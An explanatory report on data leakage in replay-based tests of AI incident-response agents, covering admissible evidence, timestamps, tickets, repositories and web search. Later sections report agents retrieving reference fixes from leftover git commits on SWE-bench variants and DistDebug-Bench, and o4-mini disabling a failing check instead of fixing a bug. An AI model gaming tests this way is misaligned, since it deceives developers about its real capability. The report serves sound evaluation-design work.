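# Data leakage when AI agents are tested on past incidents

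## How agents are tested on past incidents

In computer operations, an incident is an unplanned failure or degradation that someone has to diagnose and resolve, such as a shop's checkout page not loading or an intruder getting into a server. Software companies now give part of this work to AI agents, which are language models that can query a system, read the results and choose the next step. Developers often test an agent by giving it an incident that engineers have already resolved and checking whether it reaches the same answer. But whoever builds the test knows how the incident was resolved, and some of that information can get into the material the agent reads. This is called data leakage, and it can make an agent look more capable than it is.

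### The incident and its records

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of AI in running online services, defines an incident as an interval in which a service violates or credibly threatens one of its operating targets. It distinguishes symptoms from the root cause, which it defines as the earliest condition in the causal chain that an operator could have acted on. In its example, a new release of a payment service keeps objects in a cache with no size limit. Memory fills up, the program keeps pausing to clear it, and payment calls slow down. The checkout service retries those calls, and the extra traffic slows everything further. The slowness triggers the alert, several steps after the release in the causal chain. Restarting the program may help temporarily, but only rolling back the release removes the cause.

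In an invented example, an online shop's checkout service reaches its database through a limited number of connections. A change cuts that limit by 90%, so customers' requests have to wait for a free connection and the checkout page slows down.

| Time | What happens | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 13:50 | A change cuts the checkout service's database connection limit from 200 to 20 | Change-log entry, not yet searchable |
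| 14:02 | A latency alert fires and opens a ticket | Alert, ticket |
| 14:05 | The agent starts work | The agent's queries and notes |
| 14:20 | The change-log entry becomes searchable | Change-log entry |
| 14:31 | Engineers roll back the change | Record of the rollback |
| 14:40 | An engineer names the cause | Ticket comment |
| Day 2 | Engineers commit a fix and add an alert for exhausted connections | Fix commit, new alert rule |
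| Day 7 | The team publishes a postmortem and revises the runbook | Postmortem, revised runbook |

Zhao and colleagues divide an incident into detection, triage (grouping alerts and finding an owner), localisation, diagnosis, mitigation and learning. Detection relies on telemetry, the data a running system emits about itself. Metrics are numbers sampled over time, such as latency or free memory. Logs are lines of text that programs write as they run, and a trace records the path of a single request through the services that handle it. An alert is a rule applied to this data. When the rule fires, it usually opens a ticket, where people record their work on the problem.

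D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, followed one team at Amazon Web Services through 17 weeks and 232 tickets. Alarms opened 203 of the tickets and customers opened 29. An alarm ticket included the times at which the metric crossed its threshold, a description of the alarm and a link to a page of the runbook, a document with steps for checking and repairing known problems. Eight engineers from the team that developed the service took weekly turns on call, so the person answering a ticket had often helped write the software.

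Larger incidents need more people and more order. Google's *Incident Response*, a chapter of its handbook for site reliability engineers (SREs, the people who keep its services running), recommends a clear line of command, defined roles and a working record of the debugging. In Google's *Managing Incidents*, part of that record is a chat channel where software bots post alerts alongside the responders' messages. The channel helps people follow changes of state during the incident and analyse it afterwards. As a result, one file can contain early guesses, mistaken leads and the eventual answer.

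Engineers can stop the harm from an incident, which is called mitigation, before they fix the defect that caused it. In the checkout incident, the rollback at 14:31 is the mitigation, and the fix is a commit (a recorded change to the code) made a day later. The postmortem is the written account of what went wrong and what to change. According to Google's *incident management guide*, the postmortem's action items are added to the team's list of planned work, so an incident can lead to changes in the software, monitoring and documentation.

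Runbooks can change quickly. During the first eight weeks of D'Antonio and Xie's study, the team's documentation grew from 57 files to 73 and from about 61,000 words to about 76,000. In the second half of the study, an agent helped edit it. After a ticket closed, the agent compared its own first response with the actual resolution and proposed additions. The pages for individual alarms also include an annotated history of related tickets. A runbook copied in week eight therefore differs from the one a responder opened in week one, partly because of the incidents in between.

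*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) leaves this learning stage out of the lifecycle, listing only detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation. That may be sensible for someone running a service, but it omits the records that explain the cause most fully, which someone building a test needs.

### What an agent does with them

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the agent's job with a case much like the checkout incident. Latency exceeds its target after a routine deployment, and the agent has to look up recent changes and who owns the service, run a few queries to distinguish between possible explanations, and propose a mitigation such as turning off a feature or rerouting traffic. Any action then goes through checks that the agent cannot skip. Finding what caused the incident is called root cause analysis.

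At 14:05 the checkout agent would have the alert, the ticket, the telemetry so far and the old runbook. It could see that requests were waiting for database connections, but it couldn't look up the change that caused this because the change-log entry isn't searchable until 14:20. A good answer might be "the service has run out of connections; find out whether someone changed the limit". That is less than the engineers know at 14:40, but it is still useful.

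Speed matters in this work. The agent in D'Antonio and Xie's study posted its first comment after a median of 36 seconds. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a Google system that has about two minutes to gather monitoring data, logs, change records and similar past incidents before a human sees the alert. That system is read-only. Another system, AI Operator, also selects a mitigation. It needs human approval for critical operations but acts alone on minor incidents.

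Most published systems do not act on the running service. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems that use language models and found that fourteen give advice, six investigate with read-only access, and two can change the service within set limits. A test has to establish different things for each kind of agent, because a wrong suggestion wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time, but a wrong restart can make the outage worse.

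### How a replay is built

A replay is a test in which the agent works on a past incident from stored evidence. Building one requires a snapshot of that evidence, a reference answer hidden from the agent, and a rule for scoring the agent's answer against the reference answer.

Barton's *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* explains how the monitoring company Datadog came to this design. The team first tested the agent's tools one at a time, but many failures came from the way the agent combined their results. It also tried rerunning investigations on live systems, but the systems kept changing, and once the telemetry had expired nobody could repeat the run. Datadog now keeps, for each case, the root cause and a "world snapshot" of the signals that existed when the problem occurred. The snapshot preserves the queries an investigator would need and the structure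 of the signals, rather than the raw data. It also covers services unrelated to the failure, since a real investigator has to sift through those too.

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how evidence is stored and replayed. The builders created its 754 cases by deliberately causing faults in two test applications, but their method would also suit real incidents. After confirming that a fault has taken hold, they run twelve diagnostic tools against the broken system, with every argument that makes sense for the case, and save each response. The smaller application needs about 600 saved responses per case and the larger about 1,700. During the test, the agent chooses which tools to run, on which targets and in what order, and the interface returns the saved responses. A query outside the saved set returns an error or an empty result, so the agent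 can find only the evidence that the builders chose to save.

Test builders who lack telemetry can start from documents. Tran and colleagues took public post-incident reviews from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, Atlassian and GitHub, and cut each summary back to the details known when the incident was first reported. Security tests are similar but use different evidence. In *SecRespond* (2026), the agent receives a disk snapshot of a cloud host taken after a complete staged attack, along with alerts and scan results from the host's security software.

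The reference answer has to come from someone who knows what happened. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that when an engineer at Google declares an incident mitigated, the incident software immediately proposes a list of the mitigations that were applied. The engineer accepts, corrects or rejects each item, and the resulting list becomes the reference answer for later tests. Datadog builds many of its reference answers from customers' feedback on earlier investigations, and its own agent drafts the causal chain.

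Scoring rules vary in strictness. Datadog uses a language model, aligned with human judgments, to give a pass or a fail. Google also uses a language model to grade the investigation, but checks the proposed action for an exact match, so "roll back" gets no credit unless the agent also names the right program and version. For the checkout incident, a strict rule would require the agent to name both the service and the connection limit, while a loose one might accept "database trouble".

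Another weakness of scoring only the final answer is that a correct diagnosis would get the same credit whether the agent finished its investigation, worked from partial evidence, or copied the answer from a ticket comment. Wang and colleagues also checked whether agents had gathered the evidence needed to support their diagnosis. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, named the right cause without gathering all of that evidence in 33.1% of cases on one application and 29.4% on the other. Some of those answers may have been reasonable inferences from the evidence it had.

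### Other ways to test

Researchers can also inject faults into a system instead of waiting for incidents to happen. They then know the true cause, and they can test the agent on a running system, where it can attempt a repair and see the effect. *Incident-Arena* (2026) has 20 such tasks on real business applications, and a program checks each repair while traffic keeps flowing or after the affected service restarts. Some simulated incidents draw on real cases. *SIR-Bench* (2026), for example, bases 794 simulated attacks on 129 patterns from a company's security response records.

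Live test systems also have problems. Wang and colleagues note that the same injected fault can differ in severity, duration and reach from one run to the next, so two agents tested separately may face different conditions. For every run, testers also have to start with a clean system, warm it up, check that the fault has taken effect and restore the system afterwards. Zhao and colleagues add that injected faults differ from failures that build up gradually, overlap or start at an outside supplier, and that agents may learn to recognise recurring patterns in a benchmark.

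In shadow mode the agent watches live incidents and writes down what it would conclude or do, but changes nothing. Limited production use, often called a canary, goes one step further and permits a narrow, reversible action on the real service. Zhao and colleagues arrange all these settings as an evaluation ladder, ordered by how much changing state, interaction and risk each involves. Applied to the checkout incident, it looks like this:

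| Setting | What the agent faces | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Static data | A fixed file of logs and metrics from day 1 | Whether the agent knows what to look up |
| Replay | Stored responses to its own queries, as of 14:05 | How much the result owes to hindsight |
| Sandbox or live test system | A copy of the shop in which a tester has set the limit to 20 | How the agent copes with failures nobody planned |
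| Shadow mode | The real incident from 14:05, with no power to act | Whether its actions would have helped |
| Limited production | The real incident, with permission to roll back one kind of change | How it behaves beyond that permission |

Under the ladder's rule, no claim may go beyond the highest rung tested. Zhao and colleagues write that replay adds the mix of failures found in production but "retains hindsight". In the checkout incident, for example, someone who builds a replay after day 7 has the ticket comment, the fix and the postmortem, and must keep all three from the agent. In shadow mode, the agent runs on day 1, before any of those records exist.

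The order of the middle rungs is less settled than the table suggests. Zhao and colleagues also grade published evidence, and they rank a replay of production incidents above a test with injected faults, even one run on a live system. The ladder puts the sandbox above replay. Both orders are defensible, and neither method can replace the other, because a replay contains failures that really happened and a sandbox lets the agent act on a system that responds.

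Controlled comparisons of outcomes in production are scarce. None of the 22 systems in the survey has one. Google, which is not in the survey, found in A/B tests that giving on-call engineers an AI-written hypothesis about the cause cut the average time to mitigation by 10%, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, who give no details of the trial. That result concerns advice to humans, so it would not justify letting an agent act alone.

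### Why teams still use replay

Bilal and colleagues give a reason for injecting faults that also explains the appeal of replay: real incidents are "rare, costly, and unevenly observed". The team in D'Antonio and Xie's study received about 14 tickets a week, some of them duplicates, across every kind of problem its service had. A shadow trial there could run for months without an exhausted connection pool occurring. With replay, the team could test an agent on that failure at any time, and repeat the test on a new version.

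Datadog wanted this repeatability. Barton describes an early feature that gave the agent the service's name from the alert at the start of each investigation. It worked in a handful of test cases but elsewhere pulled in irrelevant signals and made investigations worse. The team found out only when misses became widespread inside the company. Datadog now runs its full set of cases every week. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, the team knew within days which kinds of investigation the new model improved and which it harmed. Google runs its tests nightly on a rolling set of recent incidents, which also keeps the cases relevant to its current systems.

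Researchers outside such companies have fewer options. Most incident records are private, as Tran and colleagues note, and even public reviews often lack a usable account of the cause. Tran and colleagues considered nine providers and kept five. Academic benchmarks therefore rely heavily on injected faults, while the most detailed replays are held by the firms that sell or operate the agents, and outsiders cannot inspect the snapshots.

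Zhao and colleagues recommend replay as an early step towards deployment, before shadow mode and supervised action. It takes little effort and can rule out a bad agent before it reaches a live service. Barton calls the snapshot a one-way door because nobody can reconstruct telemetry once it expires. Datadog had to discard many early cases because their snapshots were too narrow. A team that wants to replay the checkout incident must therefore choose what to save before its telemetry expires, possibly in the same week it is writing the postmortem.

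## What counts as leakage

When a team replays the checkout incident, leaving out everything written after the incident ended isn't enough to prevent leakage. The rollback at 14:31 happened during the incident, so an agent at 14:05 in the replay could still read about it and would have little need to investigate.

### The definition

Leakage is the presence in the decision context of information that the agent could not have had at decision time in the use that the test simulates. The decision context is everything the agent can read or query while it works, including its tools, its memory and the web. Decision time, *t*, is the moment in the incident at which the test has the agent act. Each item *x* also has an availability time, *a*(*x*), the earliest moment at which a responder could have read it. The items that the agent may see at *t* form the admissible set:

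*A*(*t*) = { *x* : *a*(*x*) ≤ *t*, and the deployed agent would have had access to *x* at *t* }

A replay leaks if the decision context contains anything outside *A*(*t*). This includes a file the agent never opens, although such a leak doesn't change the agent's score.

Information that existed before the agent starts is still leakage if the deployed agent could not have accessed it. Suppose an engineer writes "did someone touch the database settings?" in a private chat channel at 14:04, and the agent starts at 14:05. If the deployed agent cannot read that channel, a replay that includes the message gives the tested agent help that the real one will not get.

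Both conditions depend on the use that the test simulates. A fix commit is a leak only if the agent being tested would have to work without it in that use. If the same shop had another agent that drafted postmortems on day 3, the rollback, the ticket comment and the fix commit would be ordinary inputs for that agent.

This dependence on purpose goes back to work on data mining, where people build models that predict an outcome from past records. Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in Data Mining*, define leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". To decide what is legitimate, they first make the goal of the model explicit. In one of their examples, a bank wants to predict which potential customers will open an account, and its data include an account number, which only people who opened an account have.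 In another, a phone company wants to predict which customers will leave, and its data include the name of the employee who interviewed each one. The name also reveals the outcome, though less obviously, because one employee handled the customers who had already given notice. A ticket's "assigned team" field can leak the cause of an incident in the same way if someone changed it to "database" once the cause was known.

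Their remedy starts during data collection, with a record of which data can legitimately be used for which prediction. The next step, which they call learn-predict separation, lets a model learn from the outcomes of past cases but keeps the outcome of the case it is predicting out of its inputs. In a replay, a team may therefore teach its agent with old incidents and their causes, but it gives the cause of the checkout incident only to the scorer.

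Some illegitimate inputs are old enough to pass any check on dates. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, give the example of a model that predicts high blood pressure from data that include whether the patient takes drugs for it. The prescription may predate the prediction by years, but it is still a proxy for the answer, at least if the model is meant to find undiagnosed people.

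### Why event time is not enough

A record's timestamp often gives the time of the event, not the time when someone could first read about it. A snapshot that keeps every record stamped before decision time can therefore include information that nobody could have read by then. Four records from the checkout incident show the difference between the two times.

| Record | Event it describes | First readable | Admissible at 14:05? |
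|---|---|---|---|
| Alert for slow checkout | 14:02 | 14:02 | Yes |
| Change-log entry for the new limit | 13:50 | 14:20 | No |
| Ticket comment naming the cause | 13:50 | 14:40 | No |
| Postmortem's account of the change | 13:50 | Day 7 | No |

A filter on event time would let all four through. The last three also differ in how much they reveal. A responder who reads the change log at 14:20 learns that someone cut the limit, but that entry may be one of dozens that day. The comment and the postmortem identify that change as the cause. An agent that reads the postmortem at 14:25 therefore has an unfair advantage, even though the change log already shows the change by then.

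Database designers similarly distinguish valid time, the period in which a fact holds in the world, from transaction time, when the database recorded it. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to audit a benchmark in which models predict, for example, how a user's listening will be spread across music genres. Models may also use the correct answers to earlier questions, but under the audit's rule they may receive an answer only after every event it summarises has occurred. On three of the benchmark's four datasets, each answer covered a single day about five days after its date stamp, yet the test gave it to the models right after the stamp.

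Even that rule is too lenient for incidents, because it doesn't account for the delay between an event and a readable record of it. The limit change was complete at 13:50, but nobody could look it up for another half hour. Transaction time can also be too early, because the change system may have stored the entry immediately and made it searchable later.

Hospital records have the same delays. In *ClinSeekAgent*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that search a patient's records up to a cutoff. They count a laboratory result as available from when the hospital stored it, which is later than when the sample was taken. They treat diagnosis codes as unavailable until the hospital stay ends, because staff assign the codes only then.

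Combining records can hide the fact that one of them arrived late. If a builder joins the 14:02 alert to the change log by service and event time, the resulting row is stamped 14:02 but contains the limit change. A combined record is available only once all its parts are, so this row's availability time is 14:20. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), which is about predicting students' results from course software logs, sets out a procedure to prevent this error. The tester removes everything after the cutoff from each source before joining them, records the latest timestamp behind each group of inputs, and stops the run if that timestamp falls after the cutoff. If a field's timestamp doesn't guarantee that anyone could have seen it in time, the tester leaves the field out or states an assumption about when it became visible.

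### Decisions that take several minutes

So far *t* has been a single moment, but an agent's investigation takes time. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that diagnoses incidents in the company's recommendation and ranking systems. It takes a median of seven minutes to reach a first useful hypothesis and about 15 minutes to reach a final conclusion. An agent that started on the checkout incident at 14:05 and took 15 minutes would finish at about 14:20, just as the change-log entry became searchable.

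The admissible set *A*(*t*) grows during those 15 minutes. By 14:12 it contains seven more minutes of telemetry, which might show whether the connection queue is still getting longer. At 14:20 it gains the change-log entry. It can shrink only if telemetry expires or the agent loses access to something.

A builder who freezes the evidence at 14:05 avoids leakage, but gives no credit to an agent that sensibly checks the change log again at 14:20. Saving everything once at 14:40 is much worse, because the agent's first query could return the rollback. The most faithful design runs a simulated clock and answers each query with what was available at that simulated time.

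Saved responses come back faster than live ones, so the tester has to decide how far each step moves the incident clock forward. If the clock follows the agent's real running time, a slow agent will see the change-log entry and a fast one may not. That is realistic, but in production customers would have waited several more minutes for the slow agent to get that extra evidence, so the score should count the delay. Ghosh and colleagues similarly treat speed as part of the quality of an investigation, because a correct diagnosis that arrives after mitigation has little value to the responders.

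Actions are harder to replay than queries because, once the agent does something that would have changed the system, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Suppose the agent guesses the cause at 14:10 and restores the old connection limit. In the real shop, the checkout page would probably have recovered within minutes. In the replay, latency stays high until the engineers' own rollback takes effect at 14:31, so the agent sees evidence against a correct repair. If it then restarts the service at 14:30, it may conclude that the restart fixed the problem.

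Responders learn from the results of their interventions. Ghosh and colleagues describe incidents in which a rollback failed to restore service, which weakened the theory that the change it reversed was the only cause. A replay can supply such evidence only for actions that the original responders took. It also cannot recover evidence that nobody saved, or reproduce the permissions, rate limits and timing of live systems. These gaps are not leakage, because they leave the agent with too little information, not too much. But they limit the conclusions that even a leak-free replay can support, and Meta's team uses replay to compare versions of its agent, not to recreate an incident exactly.

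### The time-replay assumption in forecasting tests

People who test forecasting systems on past events have the same problem, and some have written down what their tests assume. In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) asked language models 300 questions about events that had resolved between March and September 2026, as if the outcomes were still open. The models could search the web, but only for material dated up to the day before the recorded resolution.

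The time-replay assumption is that this cutoff recreates the information available before the outcome was known. It requires that the model's training knowledge end by the cutoff and that its searches return only what was available by then. If κ is the end of the model's training knowledge, χ the cutoff and τ the resolution time, a question is usable only when κ ≤ χ < τ. Ma and colleagues accept that κ is an approximation, because a model's knowledge may not end on the date its developer gives.

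A question leaks information if its wording, or the order of its options, presupposes the outcome, and no search filter can fix this. For example, an instruction to "find the change that broke checkout" tells the agent that a change was responsible and rules out a traffic surge or a supplier's outage.

The other exception is an outcome that became public before its recorded date. One question was about the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix. Its recorded resolution date was 8 June, so the models could read anything dated up to 7 June, including a report published that day that named the three drivers. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex was right in all three trials on a setting where it searched and found the report, and wrong in all three on another setting where it answered without searching. The test's rule allowed the report, so the mistake was in the choice of cutoff. A builder could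 make the same mistake with the checkout incident by treating 14:40, when an engineer named the cause, as the time the answer became public. An agent placed at 14:35 could already see the rollback.

Ma and colleagues consider it fair to ask about an outcome that is settled but not yet public. This matters more for incidents than for forecasts, because the cause of an incident has nearly always happened before anyone starts looking for it. For example, the limit was already at 20 when the alert fired, and the task was to find that out.

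Changing what counts as leakage can change scores a lot. In a separate experiment, four models answered the 300 questions once with a date limit on the search and once with an added filter, in which another model removed results that seemed to come from after the cutoff. Scores on a 100-point scale were 12.65 to 16.35 points higher without the filter. Some of that gap is surely leakage, but it is unclear how much, because the filter also removed schedules and speculation about later events, which a forecaster could legitimately have read at the time. It kept only 40% to 43% of the results.

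Ma and colleagues also audited 10,000 search results that had passed the filter in their main test, and found that 137 of them stated a fact from after the cutoff. They judged each fact by when the event happened, not when it was disclosed. If a page got through the date limit and the filter, it would pass the audit even if it revealed an earlier event only after the cutoff. The change-log entry for 13:50 is this kind of record.

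### Faults that look similar

Training contamination is the presence of test material in the model's training data. A contaminated model may remember the answer rather than find it in the replay. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, distinguishes this from leakage during the test, which it calls "solution contamination" and which can occur even when the test material is newer than the model. Training contamination can also occur without any leakage during the test. If the shop published its postmortem and a developer later trained a model on it, even a perfect snapshot from 14:05 would not make the test fair.

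Faults that testers inject can leave another kind of clue. The program that lowered the connection limit might still appear in the list of running processes, under a name that reveals its purpose. Strictly, this fails the access condition, because a deployed agent would never find a testing tool behind a real incident. But it deserves separate treatment because the clue is about how someone built the test, not how an incident ended, and no cutoff will remove it. The tester has to hide the tool or inject the fault more realistically.

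An agent can also get a high score without doing the task and without any forbidden information. CAISI calls this grader gaming. In one of its examples, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a check in the code fail under certain conditions, but it disabled the check instead. Similarly, a checkout agent graded only on latency could score well by turning most customers away.

Even public information can count as leakage. A postmortem that the company has published, for example, would ruin a replay. In computer security, by contrast, a data leak usually means that confidential data have reached someone who should not have them. Customers' names in a snapshot's logs may be a leak in that sense, but they are unlikely to help with the diagnosis.

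Then there are plain labelling errors. If the reference answer blames the network, an agent that correctly names the connection limit loses a mark, though it has seen nothing it shouldn't. The two faults can occur together. In the music-genre benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that the documentation described each answer as covering the following week, when it covered a single day. That is an error about the label. Giving the answers to the models too early is leakage, and correcting the documentation would not have cured it. Had each answer really covered a week, the models would still have received it before the week was over. (A label can also be accurate and yet depend on hindsight, which is a different problem again.)

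### Hard cases

A postmortem of an earlier, similar incident is admissible. Suppose the shop's search service ran out of database connections in March, the team published its analysis in April, and the checkout incident happened in June. An engineer or an agent on call in June could have read it. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, take the same view of agents that build machine learning models for competitions. They count as leakage any knowledge of the target task that an agent would lack if the task were really new. They don't count experience from earlier tasks, because human practitioners gain experience the same way.

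They do exclude anything that the target task could have influenced. Their collection includes two rounds of a mathematics contest for AI. According to its description, the later round builds on the earlier one, and one of its gold-medal solutions reuses code from the earlier round's winning solution. An agent tested on the earlier round should therefore not learn from the later one, even though it is nominally a different task. The same rule applies to a store of earlier incidents. If someone added "see also the checkout incident" to the March postmortem in July, only the version from before July is admissible.

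A ticket description that someone silently edited after closure is not admissible, whatever its date. The ticket opened at 14:02 with the words "checkout slow". If an engineer changes this on day 2 to "checkout slow, connection limit too low", many ticket systems will still show 14:02 as the creation time. The builder can handle this by treating each version as a separate item with its own availability time. If the system keeps no edit history, the builder can't tell which version survives, and the strict procedure for student logs would require removing the field. The agent still needs a description of the problem, so the builder could use the original alert, which Ghosh and colleagues use as the starting point for their replays.

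A guess that a reporter made at the time isn't leakage, even if it was right. If a support worker wrote in the ticket at 14:03, "maybe someone changed the database limit again?", the guess makes the case easy, but the people handling the incident had the same clue. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 past incidents involving Volvo's driverless mining trucks, where tickets sometimes include the reporter's theory of the cause. The researchers kept the theories but showed each one to only one of several analyst agents, so that a bad guess would not steer the rest. In one case, a simpler system used for comparison followed a misleading theory. In another, only the analyst that had seen the reporter's theory produced a fully correct explanation. Deleting only the correct guesses would mean selecting evidence based on what turned out to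 be true, and would make the test harder than the real job.

Web search is the case most likely to cause disagreement, because a deployed agent may have it too. The tool then meets the access condition, but each page it returns must still meet the condition on time. At 14:10 on day 1, a search for the checkout error might have found the database maker's manual. The same search a month later might find the shop's own postmortem. Jin and colleagues point out that agents with web search can retrieve the winning write-ups of the competition they are being tested on. Ideally the tester would limit the search to pages as they stood on day 1, but pages change and dates on the web are unreliable. Turning search off prevents leakage through it but removes a tool that the real agent would have, so the replay may understate what the agent can do.

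## Fixes, comments and postmortems written after the incident

By day 7 of the checkout incident, anyone can read the cause in a ticket comment, a fix commit or the postmortem. These are post-resolution artefacts, records that people create or change once they know the cause or the fix. None of them existed at 14:05, when the agent starts work, but in a replay the agent can still find them through the incident record, the code repository or a web search.

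| Route | What the checkout agent could find | What it gives away | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident record | The 14:40 comment, a rewritten title, the final owner | The cause, or the team whose system contained it | Rebuild the ticket as it stood at 14:05 |
| Code repository | The fix commit from day 2 | The faulty setting and its repair | Delete later commits from the agent's copy |
| Web search | The postmortem, if the shop published it | The whole causal chain | Search only saved copies of older pages, or cut off the network |

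### The incident record

A ticket changes for as long as people work on it. Many ticket systems show only the latest value of each field, so an export made a month after the incident contains the ticket in its final state.

A ticket's closing comment often names the cause, but other fields can also leak information and are easier to miss. Suppose the checkout ticket opened with low severity and the web team as its owner. By evening, someone has raised the severity, passed the ticket to the database team and picked "configuration change" from a menu of closing reasons. An agent that reads the owner and the closing reason has most of the diagnosis before it runs a query. It learns less from the severity, but can still infer that the problem was more than a brief glitch. If it also knows that the trouble ended just after 14:31, it can look for whatever changed at 14:31.

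Researchers who mined issue trackers, the databases in which software projects record bugs and requests, had this problem long before anyone tested AI agents. *Be Careful of When* (Tu et al., 2018) examined research that used such data to detect duplicate reports, locate faulty code or predict how long a fix would take. The fields in an issue report change over time, and researchers often used the values from the day they collected the data instead of the day someone would have needed the prediction. Tu and co-authors repeated three typical studies with values from the right time and found that the leak had biased the results, though not strikingly. The summary, component and assignee fields had the largest effect.

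An agent may gain more from the same ticket than those older models did, because it can read a comment that names the cause and repeat it, whereas the older models treated a field as one input among many.

To control this leakage, the test builder can restore the ticket to how it read at the test's cutoff time. If the system logs every edit, the builder can apply the edits in order up to that time. Comments are easier to filter because each usually has its own timestamp. The builder should remove every comment written after the cutoff, not just those that name the cause, because a comment like "not the network, we checked" also saves the agent some work.

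In their study of Volvo's mining trucks, Seegers and colleagues had to limit what agents could access in both the incident record and the repository. They list fixes, later code history, developers' discussions and notes on the correct answer as possible sources of leakage. For each of the 12 held-out incidents, the agents received the ticket, the vehicle's recording and a copy of the code from immediately before the fix, with limited earlier history. The agents could not access the diagnosis, the fix or any later history. The team also designed its prompts, background files and rules of thumb on a smaller, separate set of incidents, so it did not tune the agents to the test cases.

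Under these conditions, a group of specialised agents working together had the faulty file among its top three explanations in 10 of the 12 cases, compared with 8 for a single agent. The study by Seegers and colleagues is a good example of how to isolate an incident, but it gives no estimate of how much the isolation matters because they did not run a version with the later records left in. The incidents and the code are confidential, so outsiders can't inspect the snapshots, but the model is also less likely to have seen the answers in training.

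### The code repository

Software teams usually keep their code in a Git repository, which stores each saved change as a commit with a short message explaining it. To recreate an old bug, the test's builder typically copies the whole repository and resets the visible files to a commit from before the fix. The later commits, including the fix, are still in the copy. An agent that searches the full history for words from the bug report can find the fix and read the changed lines.

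This happened on SWE-bench, a test in which coding agents fix problems that users reported in public software projects. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks. According to SWE-bench, human reviewers checked that each task had a clear problem description and correct tests, and that an agent could solve it with the information given. A task can pass all these checks even if its container (the packaged environment in which the agent works) also holds the answer.

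In 2025, people reading transcripts of agents' runs noticed that some agents had found the fix by searching later commits. The maintainers already had code to remove those commits and had believed it was sufficient, but it missed some. They corrected the code and issued new containers. They said the fault had affected only a tiny fraction of runs, mostly by recent models, but they based that estimate on a quick first search and had no automatic way to check old transcripts then.

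The benchmark had been public for more than a year by then. One maintainer suggested that the fault had gone unnoticed because earlier models didn't exploit it. If so, a leak can have no effect on results until a more capable agent is tested, and a builder can't conclude that an environment is clean just because earlier agents never cheated in it.

SWE-bench (2025) later described another check, a script that compares submitted fixes with the reference fixes and looks for submissions in which a high share match exactly. A match is only a reason to look closer, because some bugs have one natural fix and a model may remember a public fix from its training.

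Other tests built in the same way had the same fault. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) describe a model in training at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. That would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, above much bigger models, but its scores on other benchmarks showed no such jump. The agent had been finding reference solutions in the repository's later history. The team then found the same weakness in Multi-SWE-bench and in the code that builds the environments for SWE-PolyBench. SWE-bench Multilingual removed other branches of the history but kept tags, which typically mark releases and can also lead to the fix.

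### How much history to delete

Some testers delete more of a repository's history than others. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a set-up that removes all history after the date of the original issue and blocks the network. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, replaces the entire history with a single commit before the agent starts and restores the original only for scoring.

Deleting the whole commit history is simple and hard to get wrong, but it also removes the earlier commits, which a real engineer would have. In the checkout incident, the cause is a recent change. If the connection limit were stored in a file in the repository, an agent without the history could see that the limit was 20 but not that it had been 200 until 13:50.

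Earlier history won't always help much. Seegers and colleagues had one of their agents look for recent code changes that might have caused the failure. It found evidence of such a change in only one of the 12 incidents, and the experts rejected the explanation it built on that evidence. Still, a test that deletes all history can't show whether an agent would have used that history well.

A common cut-off is the commit just before the fix, but for incidents this is often too late. The checkout team committed its fix on day 2, but it had already rolled back the limit at 14:31 on day 1. If the limit is in the repository, the code from just before the fix has it back at 200. The agent would look for the fault in files that no longer contain it, and the most recent history would reveal the mitigation, an engineer changing 20 to 200. Cutting at 14:05 avoids both problems. For an ordinary bug that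 nobody touches between the report and the fix, the two cut-offs give nearly the same code, which may be why builders of coding tests seldom need to distinguish them.

### DistDebug-Bench before and after the repair

*DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest count of how often agents come across later commits. It tests how well agents diagnose 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. Each agent receives the bug report, any attached logs or error traces, and the code from before the fix. It has to identify the blocks of code that caused the failure, but doesn't have to repair them. The main score is the share of the correct blocks that it finds.

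Three annotators independently used the historical fix to identify the correct blocks for each bug, then settled their differences. The 120 bugs have 219 such blocks, and the median block is four lines long. The strongest model tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, found 72.6% of the blocks and 86.1% of the files that contained them, so agents often reached the right file without finding the right lines.

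For ZooKeeper, a service that other programs use to coordinate, the team began with 4,789 public issues. Automatic filters left 99, people inspected 50 of those, and 18 made it into the benchmark. The inspectors checked that someone could diagnose each bug from the report and its attachments alone. They also removed or ignored later comments that revealed the cause or the planned fix.

In its early experiments, the team left later commits in the repository, and the transcripts showed agents searching for the fixes and retrieving them. The working folders' names also contained each bug's public issue number, which the agents could search for. The team then deleted all commits made after the snapshot and gave the folders neutral names. It also discarded and reran any attempt in which the hidden issue number turned up.

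| Model | Later commits | Flagged attempts, out of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Present | 102 (28.3%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Present | 8 (2.2%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Removed | 4 (1.1%) |
| GPT-5.5 | Removed | 4 (1.1%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Removed | 3 (0.8%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Removed | 0 |

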